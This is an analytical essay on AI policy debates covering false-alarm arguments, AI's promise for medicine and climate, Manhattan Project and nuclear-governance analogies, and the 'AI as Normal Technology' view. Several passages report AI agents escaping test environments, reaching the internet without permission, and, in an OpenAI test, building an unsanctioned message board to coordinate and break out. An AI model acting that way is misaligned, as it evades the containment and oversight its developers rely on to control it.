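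Andreessen still promotes AI and has gained influence over policy. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (Spider's Web, 2026), a Polish profile, cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials call his firm before doing anything on AI. A former official said the firm's chief lobbyist could effectively veto proposed rules, but the White House denies this. When the podcaster Joe Rogan challenged him in May to make the case for AI to the public, Andreessen called it a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, but he gave no example of anyone it would help. His firm has long presented itself as a defender of small companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the biggest threat to start-ups.

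Hanson reaches much the same conclusion as before, but for different reasons. In September 2019 he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more later. His newer essay relies on the record of blocked changes. Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize in 2025 with the aim of automating all work, had in 2023 dismissed the arguments for an AI catastrophe as abstract and remote from how real systems behave. That criticism is harder to make after the attack on Hugging Face, though the attack was far from a catastrophe.

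Politics may be turning against Thiel's accelerationist camp. Gestión's *IA enfrenta resurgimiento de oposición al avance tecnológico* describes the Democratic victory in the November midterm elections as the camp's first real obstacle in years, although it predicts that Trump will veto any regulation Congress passes.

### Famines and computer clocks

The false-alarm argument relies on past predictions of catastrophe, so it doesn't need a theory of how regulators behave. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) says that human beings are terrible at foresight, "especially apocalyptic foresight". He recalls that Bertrand Russell told *Playboy* in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Five years later, he adds, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s.

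Ehrlich's forecast was wrong. Famines in the 1970s killed people in the low millions, mostly in places with war or political upheaval. He wrote in *The Population Bomb* that the deaths would come whatever emergency programmes governments began, so his forecast can't be defended by saying that the world listened. Farmers in India and Pakistan were also already planting the high-yield wheat that proved him wrong. Plant breeders had developed it because they took an earlier and less fatalistic warning about hunger seriously.

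Fear of overpopulation, which Ehrlich did much to spread, also did harm by helping to justify coercive birth control. In 1976 and 1977 India sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure.

The year-2000 computer bug was a real fault, although people often group it with false alarms. To save memory, programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent about $300 billion on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little happened. But a hospital computer in Sheffield that nobody had properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

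Looking at people who ignored a warning can help show whether it was wrong or whether it worked. Italy and Russia did much less about the Y2K bug than the United States and had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money spent on fixing it was wasted. But they also relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made for customers elsewhere. The fairest conclusion is that engineers prevented real damage and that governments overestimated how much damage there would be.

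Lists of false alarms can also mislead because their compilers leave out the warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation of something harmless. They found only four clear false alarms. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question. The agency favours precaution, so a sceptic might classify some cases differently, but would have to reclassify many of them before most counted as false alarms.

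### What past false alarms say about AI

A poor record should still lower anyone's confidence in the next alarm. Suppose that one in a hundred predictions of technological disaster came true. Someone who knew nothing else about AI should then give a warning of AI disaster a 1 percent chance of being right. Finding evidence that was ten times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not should raise the estimate to about 9 percent. In this invented example, the estimate depends on both the record and the particular evidence.

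The main reply to Bailey is that past false alarms are little evidence about a danger that works differently. Ehrlich's mistakes about crop yields and birth rates don't show whether engineers can control a machine's goals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* thinks the whole disagreement depends on how special AI is compared with other technologies. Hanson would answer that people have called every big change special, so he asks for concrete reasons, which is a fair request.

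Extinction risk is also hard to judge from history, because no one survives an extinction to record it. If the people on each of a thousand planets had a 50 percent chance of destroying themselves, and those on another thousand faced no such danger, historians on every surviving planet would find no past extinctions. They could not tell from that alone which kind of planet they lived on. Some philosophers reply that about twice as many of the safe planets would have survivors, so survival is at least weak evidence of safety. Either way, humanity's survival since 1963 does not prove that Russell's odds were foolish.

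This selection effect hides only disasters that leave no witnesses. A technology that killed a tenth of humanity would appear in the historical record. If dangers capable of causing extinction usually cause smaller catastrophes first, the scarcity of those catastrophes is somewhat reassuring. The effect also removes a reason for reassurance without giving any reason for alarm. People who warned about the year-2000 bug had direct evidence, because an engineer could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. AI researchers can test whether a model deceives its users or escapes from a test environment, but they can't test a superintelligence before one exists.

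## The case for speed drawn from other catastrophes and rival states

Pandemics and climate change are usually cited in the AI debate as dangers that AI might resemble. AI might also reduce these dangers, and some advocates of speed argue that holding it back would leave people exposed to them for longer. Others worry about who would build advanced AI if the United States slowed down. They compare AI to the atomic bomb, which American and British scientists raced to build because they feared Hitler would get it first.

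Both arguments rest on the premise that delay is dangerous, so a government cannot treat waiting as the safe choice. But they require different kinds of speed, because patients and power grids benefit when people use AI, while a country that wants to beat its rival has to develop the most capable system first.

### Cures and clinical trials

Amodei, who now wants to slow AI development, also wrote one of the most hopeful accounts of what AI could do for medicine. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI might achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology that would otherwise take 50 to 100. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if slowing AI by a year put off a general cure by a year, the delay would lead to about ten million more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled when such a delay might still be worthwhile.

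The cure would arrive less than a year late, however, if something other than a shortage of intelligence was holding medicine back. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and a trial has to last long enough for the disease to get better or worse. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for a drug against a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained a little lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. The drug still needs larger and longer trials, which a better AI model could shorten only somewhat.

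Specialised systems have also done much of AI's work in biology so far. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. In 2020 researchers at MIT found halicin, a possible antibiotic, using a neural network trained on only about 2,300 molecules. Even the MIRI treaty would let such drug discovery continue. But Amodei's forecast depends on a frontier system that could plan and direct research as well as the best biologists, and a pause would delay that system.

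### Preparing for the next pandemic

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Most of the eleven months in between went on trials and manufacturing, and an AI that produced a perfect design at once would have saved only two days.

Faster detection might not have helped much either. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, picked up reports of pneumonia in Wuhan. The human editors of ProMED, a mailing list for disease alerts, sent a fuller notice about half an hour later. Most governments then took weeks to act.

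AI could contribute more between pandemics. Researchers at Harvard and Oxford built EVEscape, which predicts which mutations would help a virus evade antibodies. Using only data from before 2020, it predicted many of the mutations that later appeared in Covid variants. Vaccine makers could use such forecasts to prepare, and producing them would not require a frontier model.

A frontier model might help more against a virus unlike any that scientists had seen. But the same ability could help somebody create such a virus, and an attacker would not have to run trials or manufacture billions of doses, as vaccine makers do. Governments could get much of the benefit by giving only vetted laboratories access to the model, so pandemic defence is a better reason to develop it than to release it to the public.

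### An estimate for the climate

The economist Nicholas Stern led the British government's 2006 review of the costs of climate change. He has since tried to estimate how much AI could cut emissions, working with a team from the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) covers three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

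New products tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills, which gives an S-shaped curve. The team rated low-carbon products on how affordable, attractive and accessible they were, and used the history of similar technologies to turn each combination of ratings into a market share. They then judged how far AI might improve the ratings by 2035 and compared this with a future in which AI did not improve them. For electricity and cars, they also estimated how much more use people could get from the same equipment.

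| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (billion tonnes) | Saving from AI in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 15.3 | 1.8 | Better forecasting and management of wind and solar power |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | 0.9 to 3.0 | Tastier and cheaper substitutes |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Shared journeys and cheaper electric vehicles |
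| All three | 27.2 | 3.2 to 5.4 | |

Almost the whole width of the range comes from food, and the food estimate is largely a guess about what people will want to eat. The upper end requires AI to help make substitutes as cheap as meat and dairy in every category, and people to replace 27 to 50 percent of the animal products they now eat with those substitutes. Without AI, the team expects people to replace 8 to 14 percent.

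Without food, the saving is 2.3 to 2.4 billion tonnes, not far from a separate estimate by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. According to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), the agency thought wide use of existing AI tools could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by around 5 percent, or a little under two billion tonnes at today's level of emissions.

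Stern and colleagues left out rebound effects, in which people respond to greater efficiency by consuming more. If AI made shared cars very cheap, for example, some passengers would stop taking the bus. They also left out how AI might help polluters, such as oil companies looking for new fields. On the other hand, they did not count savings in other sectors or the effect of better climate policy.

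Companies that sell AI had made similar claims before. Brandt and Lesser (2023), executives at Google and Boston Consulting Group, urged governments to adopt policies that would help AI cut emissions. Their companies estimated that AI could reduce global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. Stern and colleagues object that this work was not peer-reviewed and did not fully disclose its methods. Their own paper was peer-reviewed, but its underlying data are not public.

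### Schmidt's bet and the electricity bill

In 2024 an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could supply AI with energy and still meet its climate goals. ITPro reports that Schmidt said it would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". According to Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*, he also said that conservation would not be enough.

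Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, replies that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, and asks whether AI is valuable enough to justify the bet. Schmidt's reasoning also has a gap, because each additional tonne of emissions still warms the planet even if a climate goal is missed. And a government could require data centres to pay for new clean power without limiting what anyone does with AI.

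The resources committed to AI are easier to measure than its potential benefits. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its latest annual outlook, the agency expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, or roughly 3 percent of the world's electricity, and attributes about 75 percent of the increase to facilities designed for AI, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports. The forecast already accounts for shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections, and would be higher without them.

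The agency forecasts that emissions from data centres will rise by 70 percent by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Much of the new power will come from fossil fuels. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the agency expects coal to supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres in 2030, and gas to supply about 60 percent in the United States.

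These increases start from a small base. The IEA puts data-centre emissions at around 350 million tonnes in 2035, below the range of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes that Stern and colleagues assumed. In an article for RiEnergia, IEA staff give 500 million tonnes for a case of rapid AI adoption. Both figures are a small fraction of the 3.2 billion tonnes that Stern and colleagues estimate AI would save at a minimum. If AI were used as they describe, Schmidt's bet would succeed, because AI would save several times what data centres emit.

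AI-based climate solutions are not yet being deployed on anything like the necessary scale. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes this gap. The IEA's *AI and climate change* warns that nothing at present ensures wide adoption, and that the emissions savings could be marginal without it. Data centres will produce their emissions whether or not grid operators install better forecasting software.

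### Savings that do not need a better model

Nearly all the estimated climate savings would come from wider use of existing AI. Stern and colleagues considered AI "in its current format and applications", and the IEA's 5 percent refers to tools already on sale. Forecasting wind, finding methane leaks and balancing a grid are jobs for specialised programs. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle to using AI, and fragmented data as another. Engineers could keep solving both problems during a pause in frontier development.

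Advocates of speed can fairly answer that a utility with no data scientists might ask a more capable general model to write and maintain its forecasting system, so progress at the frontier could remove the obstacle that companies complain about. More capable models might also speed up research into batteries, new materials or fusion. Stern and colleagues count cheaper batteries found with AI, but only as part of a saving of 0.2 billion tonnes a year from wider use of electric vehicles. Laboratories would still have to make and test each new material. The IEA also says that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, although the energy for a single simple task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

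The climate argument is therefore mainly about deployment. It is a good reason for governments to help power companies and manufacturers adopt AI, but a weak reason to oppose limits on how fast frontier AI is developed.

### The second Manhattan Project

Using AI to fight climate change means spreading it as widely as possible, above all to China, which emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide. This conflicts with the argument from rivalry, under which the best AI should be kept from China.

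American officials have increasingly described that rivalry in terms borrowed from the atomic bomb project, as in the US-China commission's 2024 recommendation and Energy Secretary Chris Wright's phrase "Manhattan Project 2" in early 2025. Wright's department owns Los Alamos and other laboratories that grew out of the original Manhattan Project. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, which uses federal supercomputers and scientific data to train AI for research. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It promised faster science and technological dominance, and so drew on both arguments for speed.

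The Manhattan Project produced a weapon that soldiers could lock up. War on the Rocks points out that the American military requires nuclear weapons to stay "safe, secure, and under positive control", while AI companies depend on distributing their product quickly and widely. Beating a rival to a weapon is worth much less if the winner cannot control it, and in July 2026 OpenAI failed to keep its agents inside a test environment.

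Some people who worry about China also reject the comparison. In March 2025, Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang warned that an American crash programme for superintelligence could provoke China to sabotage it.

### Washington and Beijing reject pacing

The American and Chinese governments both dismissed Amodei's call for pacing within days of his essay of 12 September 2026. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, since "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

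The blogger Alberto quotes an even harsher reaction from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global rule-making. Trump thought a slowdown would let China catch up. Each could find support in Amodei's essay. Amodei wanted American companies to slow down before any agreement with China, which would narrow the gap, but he also wanted to deny China advanced chips, which would widen it. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, so Beijing had some reason to doubt that he was proposing a truce.

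Alberto likens the dispute to "Oppenheimer vs Truman". Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told President Truman in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman wanted nothing more to do with him. Alberto is similarly pessimistic about Amodei's chances, although he thinks China is so far behind that the West would keep its lead despite pacing.

### What the Allies knew about Germany

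The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for a race, because Germany was barely competing. German scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and the army began a uranium project the following year. But early in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and handed the work over to civilians. About seventy scientists worked on the German project at its height, while the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, and the Germans were still trying to achieve one in the spring of 1945.

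By early 1944, while the Allies were still developing an atomic bomb, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on one. That November, an American mission under the physicist Samuel Goudsmit reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German project. The papers convinced Goudsmit that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. He remarked to an army officer that the United States would not have to use its own. The officer answered that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

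Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the work at Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of 1944. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to resign on grounds of conscience. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. By then the United States had other reasons to continue. It was still at war with Japan, it had spent close to two billion dollars, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

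According to War on the Rocks, signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt became Einstein's biggest regret. He told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb.

The best defence of the people who built the bomb is that they could not have known Germany would give up trying to build one. In 1939 Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, a powerful chemical industry and control of the uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. Its decision in 1942 to give up was secret. If the Allies had assumed that Germany would give up and been wrong, they might have lost the war. The Germans, by contrast, underestimated the Allies. When ten of their leading scientists, held in an English country house, heard about Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe it.

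The defence is convincing as a reason to start the race, but much less so as a reason to continue it. The race began because of one rival, but it acquired its own budget, workforce and purposes, and it continued after that rival dropped out. Someone who wants to race China today because its plans are uncertain should therefore be able to say what evidence would justify slowing down.

### Judging a rival's progress

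Governments have often overestimated or underestimated their rivals. In the late 1950s American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. In 1961 satellite photographs brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25. But in July 1949 the CIA had thought the first Soviet atomic bomb was most likely to come in mid-1953, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. These errors are a reason to distrust confident claims about a rival, including the claim that it is far behind.

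A race can also create a rival. The physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, as Szilard had wanted them to in order to mislead Germany. Flyorov guessed that the work had become secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project.

Chinese AI is easier to observe than the German project was, because Chinese companies release many of their models and outsiders can test them. It is harder to see what a company or an army keeps secret. Good models also would not prove that the Chinese government is racing towards superintelligence. The IEA distinguishes the race to develop more powerful models from the race to apply AI across the economy, and finds China particularly focused on the second. If so, an American crash programme might win a race that China had not made its priority, though China might well change its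 priorities in response.

A lead in AI may not last, either. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that no technological advantage lasts long, because others copy it or find something better. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. Advocates of a race reply that recursive self-improvement could make AI an exception, since even a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. But the same process worries many of the people who want to win. Schmidt said in December 2024 that once AI systems begin to improve themselves, "we need to seriously think about unplugging" them (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). A country that unplugged its systems then would be stopping just when its lead was supposed to become permanent.

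## The case against borrowing from other catastrophes

Advocates of restraint, testing and speed disagree about which older danger AI most resembles. Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a resemblance at all. They mostly object to comparisons with nuclear weapons, and they favor different policies. Gibbons would delay the release of more capable models, while the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who may have them.

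AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy, because AI is a general-purpose technology. But a difference between two technologies weakens an argument only if the argument assumed they were alike in that respect. Each difference that critics stress defeats only some proposals.

### Many uses instead of a few

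Apart from bombs, nuclear technology is useful mainly for electricity, medicine and ship propulsion, whereas people use AI to write software, read X-rays, choose advertisements and guide drones. Nuclear diplomacy relied on this narrower range of uses. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised never to acquire one, and in return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

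Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace admires that bargain but thinks finding an equivalent for AI would be a "tall task". His essay appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a workshop of more than 60 specialists held in Washington that February. An AI bargain would need something that countries could give up while keeping most of the benefits, but a single general model may serve both a hospital and an army.

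Governments can still forbid particular uses. The workshop's participants found debate unproductive when people treated "AI" as a single thing. They preferred to ask which system would perform which task, and what a human would still control. One of the resulting policy options is a ban on giving any AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That ban could remain in place whatever happened to AI in medicine.

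This objection also applies only partly to the MIRI treaty, since its cap on training runs doesn't depend on sorting good uses from bad. But the cap would mean giving up far more than a limit on bombs does, because it would hold back every use, good or bad.

### Software that anyone can copy

For its inspections, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a country would need for its first bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Panda explains that physics largely fixes such amounts in advance, and that inspectors can try to account for all the relevant material inside a country's borders. Nobody can calculate in the same way how much computing power makes an AI model dangerous, because the danger also depends on the data, the training method and the model's design.

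The nuclear comparison is a poor guide to controlling finished models, because inspectors have nothing useful left to count once a developer has published a model. The comparison is more useful at the training stage, where chips are scarce, and Klyman and Piliero keep this part of it. Whether inspectors could track the chips is a separate problem.

They propose that governments regulate behaviour instead of possession for models that already exist. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted how their warships manoeuvred near one another and required advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, but it did not limit the number of ships. An AI version could require countries to report dangerous incidents or the start of a large training run.

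Klyman and Piliero also cite a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Neither country could stop the other from having hackers, but each could agree not to use them for this. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, so rules about behaviour have a mixed record too. These rules also come from other fields, so Klyman and Piliero have replaced one big comparison with several smaller ones.

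### Companies instead of governments

Firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to figures that Klyman and Piliero cite. Several people at the February workshop thought that Washington obscures the dominance of firms by so often invoking the Manhattan Project. A government that does not build the most advanced systems cannot manage them the way it managed the bomb, through central secrecy and direct control.

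In War on the Rocks, Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She mentions a former colleague of Sam Altman's who did not think he should have "his finger on the button". But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers may refuse an order that breaks the laws of war. AI executives, she writes, have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. On this point the nuclear comparison makes AI look better governed than it is, and Gibbons concludes that every AI company must be subject to binding oversight.

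Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, uses the same difference in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* to argue for treating AI more like nuclear technology. He points out that governments do not allow private companies to build, own or sell nuclear weapons. He sees a double standard in asking nothing of a company whose chief executive compares its technology with nuclear material.

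Daalder has a point, because private ownership reflects present policy, which governments could change. They could license AI companies or even take them over, whereas no law can make software as hard to copy as plutonium. Private control does undermine the idea that a treaty between states would be enough, because a state can only keep its promise if its own laws bind its companies. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) therefore consider domestic governance of AI more urgent than international frameworks. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 links the two by making each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI.

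### Harm that people still dispute

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left no doubt about what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and Panda suspects that nothing will. He thinks AI may instead improve gradually while armies and businesses adopt it, so that its effects spread more like those of electricity or aviation. He adds that a real breakthrough might also go unrecognised for a while, as the spread of the bomb did. Well after the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, President Truman still seems to have doubted that it had a bomb.

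A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani site Minval reprinted in Russian, argues that AI incidents so far are unlikely to create the lasting pressure that an oversight system needs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and reached the internet without permission, but these events were remote from most people's lives and had caused no large-scale damage. Anyone who expects an AI treaty because the atomic bomb eventually led to a treaty is therefore assuming a shock that may never come. This does not weaken the precautionary case, which has always been for acting without proof, and the article itself argues that the world cannot wait for an AI Hiroshima.

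*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that nuclear winter is a better model for AI harm than a missile attack. It objects that the 2023 statement on extinction encourages people to imagine AI harm as sudden and total, and that such all-or-nothing thinking made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, harvests would fail, and people would go hungry in countries that no bomb had hit. The essay argues that AI already does harm through similar chains of events, such as when fake news and images make people distrust everything they see.

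Nuclear winter is not a milder comparison, though. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, far more than the explosions would. The comparison does not favour milder policies either. Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory, argued in 1983 that roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to set off a nuclear winter, and that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below that threshold. The essay is more persuasive about where to look for harm. A government that took it seriously would study how failures could spread between food, finance and information systems, as well as what a single model can do.

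### A flattering view of nuclear history

Even if AI were just like the bomb, copying nuclear governance would make sense only if nuclear governance had worked. The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that the comparison flatters the nuclear record. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today only nine do. Admirers give much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspectors, but many countries gave up the bomb for other reasons:

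- South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, which combined security guarantees and access to markets with a threat to withdraw military support.
- Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes.
- Sweden and Switzerland found the weapons too expensive.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies.
- South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended.

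India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons. They were determined to do so and could withstand the pressure not to. China and France, two of the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, did not join it until 1992.

The article also warns against taking reassurance from the 81 years without a nuclear war, because luck can run out. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the article, puts the warning about luck in its headline.

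Recent events support this view. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. The conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years also ended without agreement. By November, American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make its government negotiate away the programme had not succeeded. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose website treats the 2025 strike on Iran as a precedent.

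This history refutes the argument that an AI agency would stop AI from spreading because inspectors and treaties stopped the bomb. It does not show that restraint is hopeless, since there are only nine nuclear states, far fewer than Kennedy feared. An AI policy based on what happened would depend less on an agency like the IAEA and more on the bargaining power of the strongest countries and the cost of the technology. It would probably still fail against a few determined governments. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, the world would not survive even one such failure, though it has so far survived four with the bomb.

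### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the fullest alternative to the catastrophe comparisons in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, through people and institutions that remain in control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

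"AI as Normal Technology" separates three things that people often lump together as AI progress: better methods, products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. Methods may improve within months, but adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about forty years. Organisations are also cautious where mistakes are dangerous, often with good reason. Epic, an American hospital-software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. When researchers checked it at a Michigan hospital, they found it had missed two thirds of the cases.

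Slow adoption gives society time to notice problems and respond. This leads Narayanan and Kapoor to reject non-proliferation, by which they mean limiting who has powerful models, for example by licensing developers or restricting the release of weights. They think it would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could do damage everywhere.

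Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so filtering email on the recipient's side is the better defence. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI does turn out to be normal.

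Resilience works best when people can repair damage faster than it spreads. They can do this with email fraud, but may not be able to with a new virus. Covid's damage spread faster than people could repair it in the eleven months before the first vaccines. A supporter of resilience would answer that governments should prepare for pandemics anyway, because pandemics also occur without AI.

The events of 2026 give mixed support to the argument about slow adoption. The energy companies that told the IEA they lacked the skills to use existing AI fit it well. The attack on Hugging Face does not, because it happened in a test, before any customer had adopted anything, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories could not have delayed it. According to Gibbons, OpenAI had given its agents a task that the designers thought impossible. The agents built an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more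 than 70,000 messages and files, and broke out to get the information they needed. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, so it does not refute the claim that ordinary security engineering can keep AI under control.

METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up mostly by using its own AI is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An AI company can adopt a new model the day it is ready, without retraining nurses or rebuilding a factory. If a few such companies can speed up AI development by themselves, slow adoption everywhere else gives society less time than they expect.

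Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", conceded a good deal to the other side in a late 2025 article written jointly with members of the AI Futures Project. Both groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it can match people at essentially all mental work, and that AI with that ability would not be normal if it arrived and went into use in the near future. Their remaining dispute is largely about when, or whether, such systems will exist. The history of electricity can't settle that dispute, because dynamos didn't help design better dynamos, as AI systems might help design better AI.

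### What comparisons can do without close similarity

Hatz replies that critics judge the nuclear analogy mainly as a source of templates, though researchers also use it for other things. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history to learn about governing AI, and checked the reference lists of what she found. The 43 works in her review fall into four areas.

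| Problem area | What researchers study | A typical lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | The years around the first bomb | Secrecy is hard to keep and may damage trust |
| International security | Deterrence and arms races | Safety work can backfire if it encourages faster deployment of immature systems |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms treaties | Chips may be easier to govern than software |
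| Domestic safety rules | The regulation of reactors, often alongside aviation | Developers should show that risks stay below limits set in advance |

The fourth group is the most optimistic, while most studies of the IAEA stress its limits as a model.

According to Hatz, the comparison is valuable in three ways, even if AI is not much like nuclear technology. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence. It provides cautionary examples of policies that failed, or that worked for the bomb but would not work for AI. It also widens the range of options people take seriously.

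Hatz's example of a borrowed concept is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because it expected rivals to sabotage the project. Nuclear deterrence worked partly because each side could see the other's missiles coming and still hit back, but a government might not notice a secret training run in time. Someone who borrows the concept can at least see which condition is missing, and Hatz thinks this precision is part of what makes the concept useful.

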